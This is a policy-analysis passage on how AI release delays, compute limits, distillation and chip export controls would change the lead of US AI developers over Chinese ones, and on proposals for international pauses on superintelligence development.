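Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says Chinese developers have been only around six months behind American ones. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap at 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI, which finds an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The article adds two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer.

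Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait on internal use would delay superintelligence by about four months, which would then leave the United States three to five months ahead. If the real gap were only three months, the same rule would put China in front. Both results assume that China would keep going at its current speed. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, it is more useful to ask what the gap would be after the United States slowed down.

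Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of better American ones, which is called distillation. They can also copy published techniques, and buy training data for less a few months after American companies have paid full price. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies released their models six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change.

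Customers would have little reason to switch to Chinese models during a short release delay. If a company had to hold its new model for 60 days, its previous one would probably still be better than a Chinese model seven months behind.

But a release delay protects the American lead largely because it lets American development continue at full speed behind closed doors. Rules that slow development itself would cost some of the lead, though perhaps less than people expect. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount, one doubling is worth

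13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

A law that halved the compute of American developers would therefore delay them by about three months. They would still have eight times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.

ChinaTalk's argument is weaker if American companies have already stopped most distillation, because Chinese developers would then lose less from a release delay. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, denies that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation. A delay also wouldn't keep a model from Chinese developers who can steal its weights, so a law that delays releases should also require strong security.

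Chip controls could offset some of the ground the US would lose to China by slowing down. Under the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centers, some existing suppliers need permission to keep serving Chinese companies after February 17, 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, expected in November, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

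According to Mint, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, it would keep about 55 percent of its compute. By the same rule of thumb, that loss would add nearly three months to the American lead, about as much as American developers would lose if a law halved their compute. In practice, the controls will have gaps. Large Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may rent computing power in countries such as Kazakhstan. Huawei's chips could also improve. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can handle long training runs.

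Qian doubts that a larger American lead over China would settle the argument, because nobody she met in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Opponents of regulation can therefore always ask for a larger one. Congress could address this by setting a threshold in the law. For example, a waiting period could lapse if government testers found that the best Chinese model was less than three months behind the best American one.

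**An international agreement** could allow a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan involves a temporary pause by both the United States and China, Semafor reports. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei would instead keep export controls in place while seeking cooperation with China. The White House has made a small start by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei notes.

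A short delay could still be useful without China's agreement. Mathur reports that Anthropic is using its six weeks to improve alignment and to protect its model weights in highly restricted computing clusters, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Other companies could use a 60-day release delay to fix weaknesses found by a new model before criminals could use it to find them too. Two months would help much less with preventing loss of control, unless the government used the time to negotiate a longer delay. Lifland doubts that researchers are within even a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to keep superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions.
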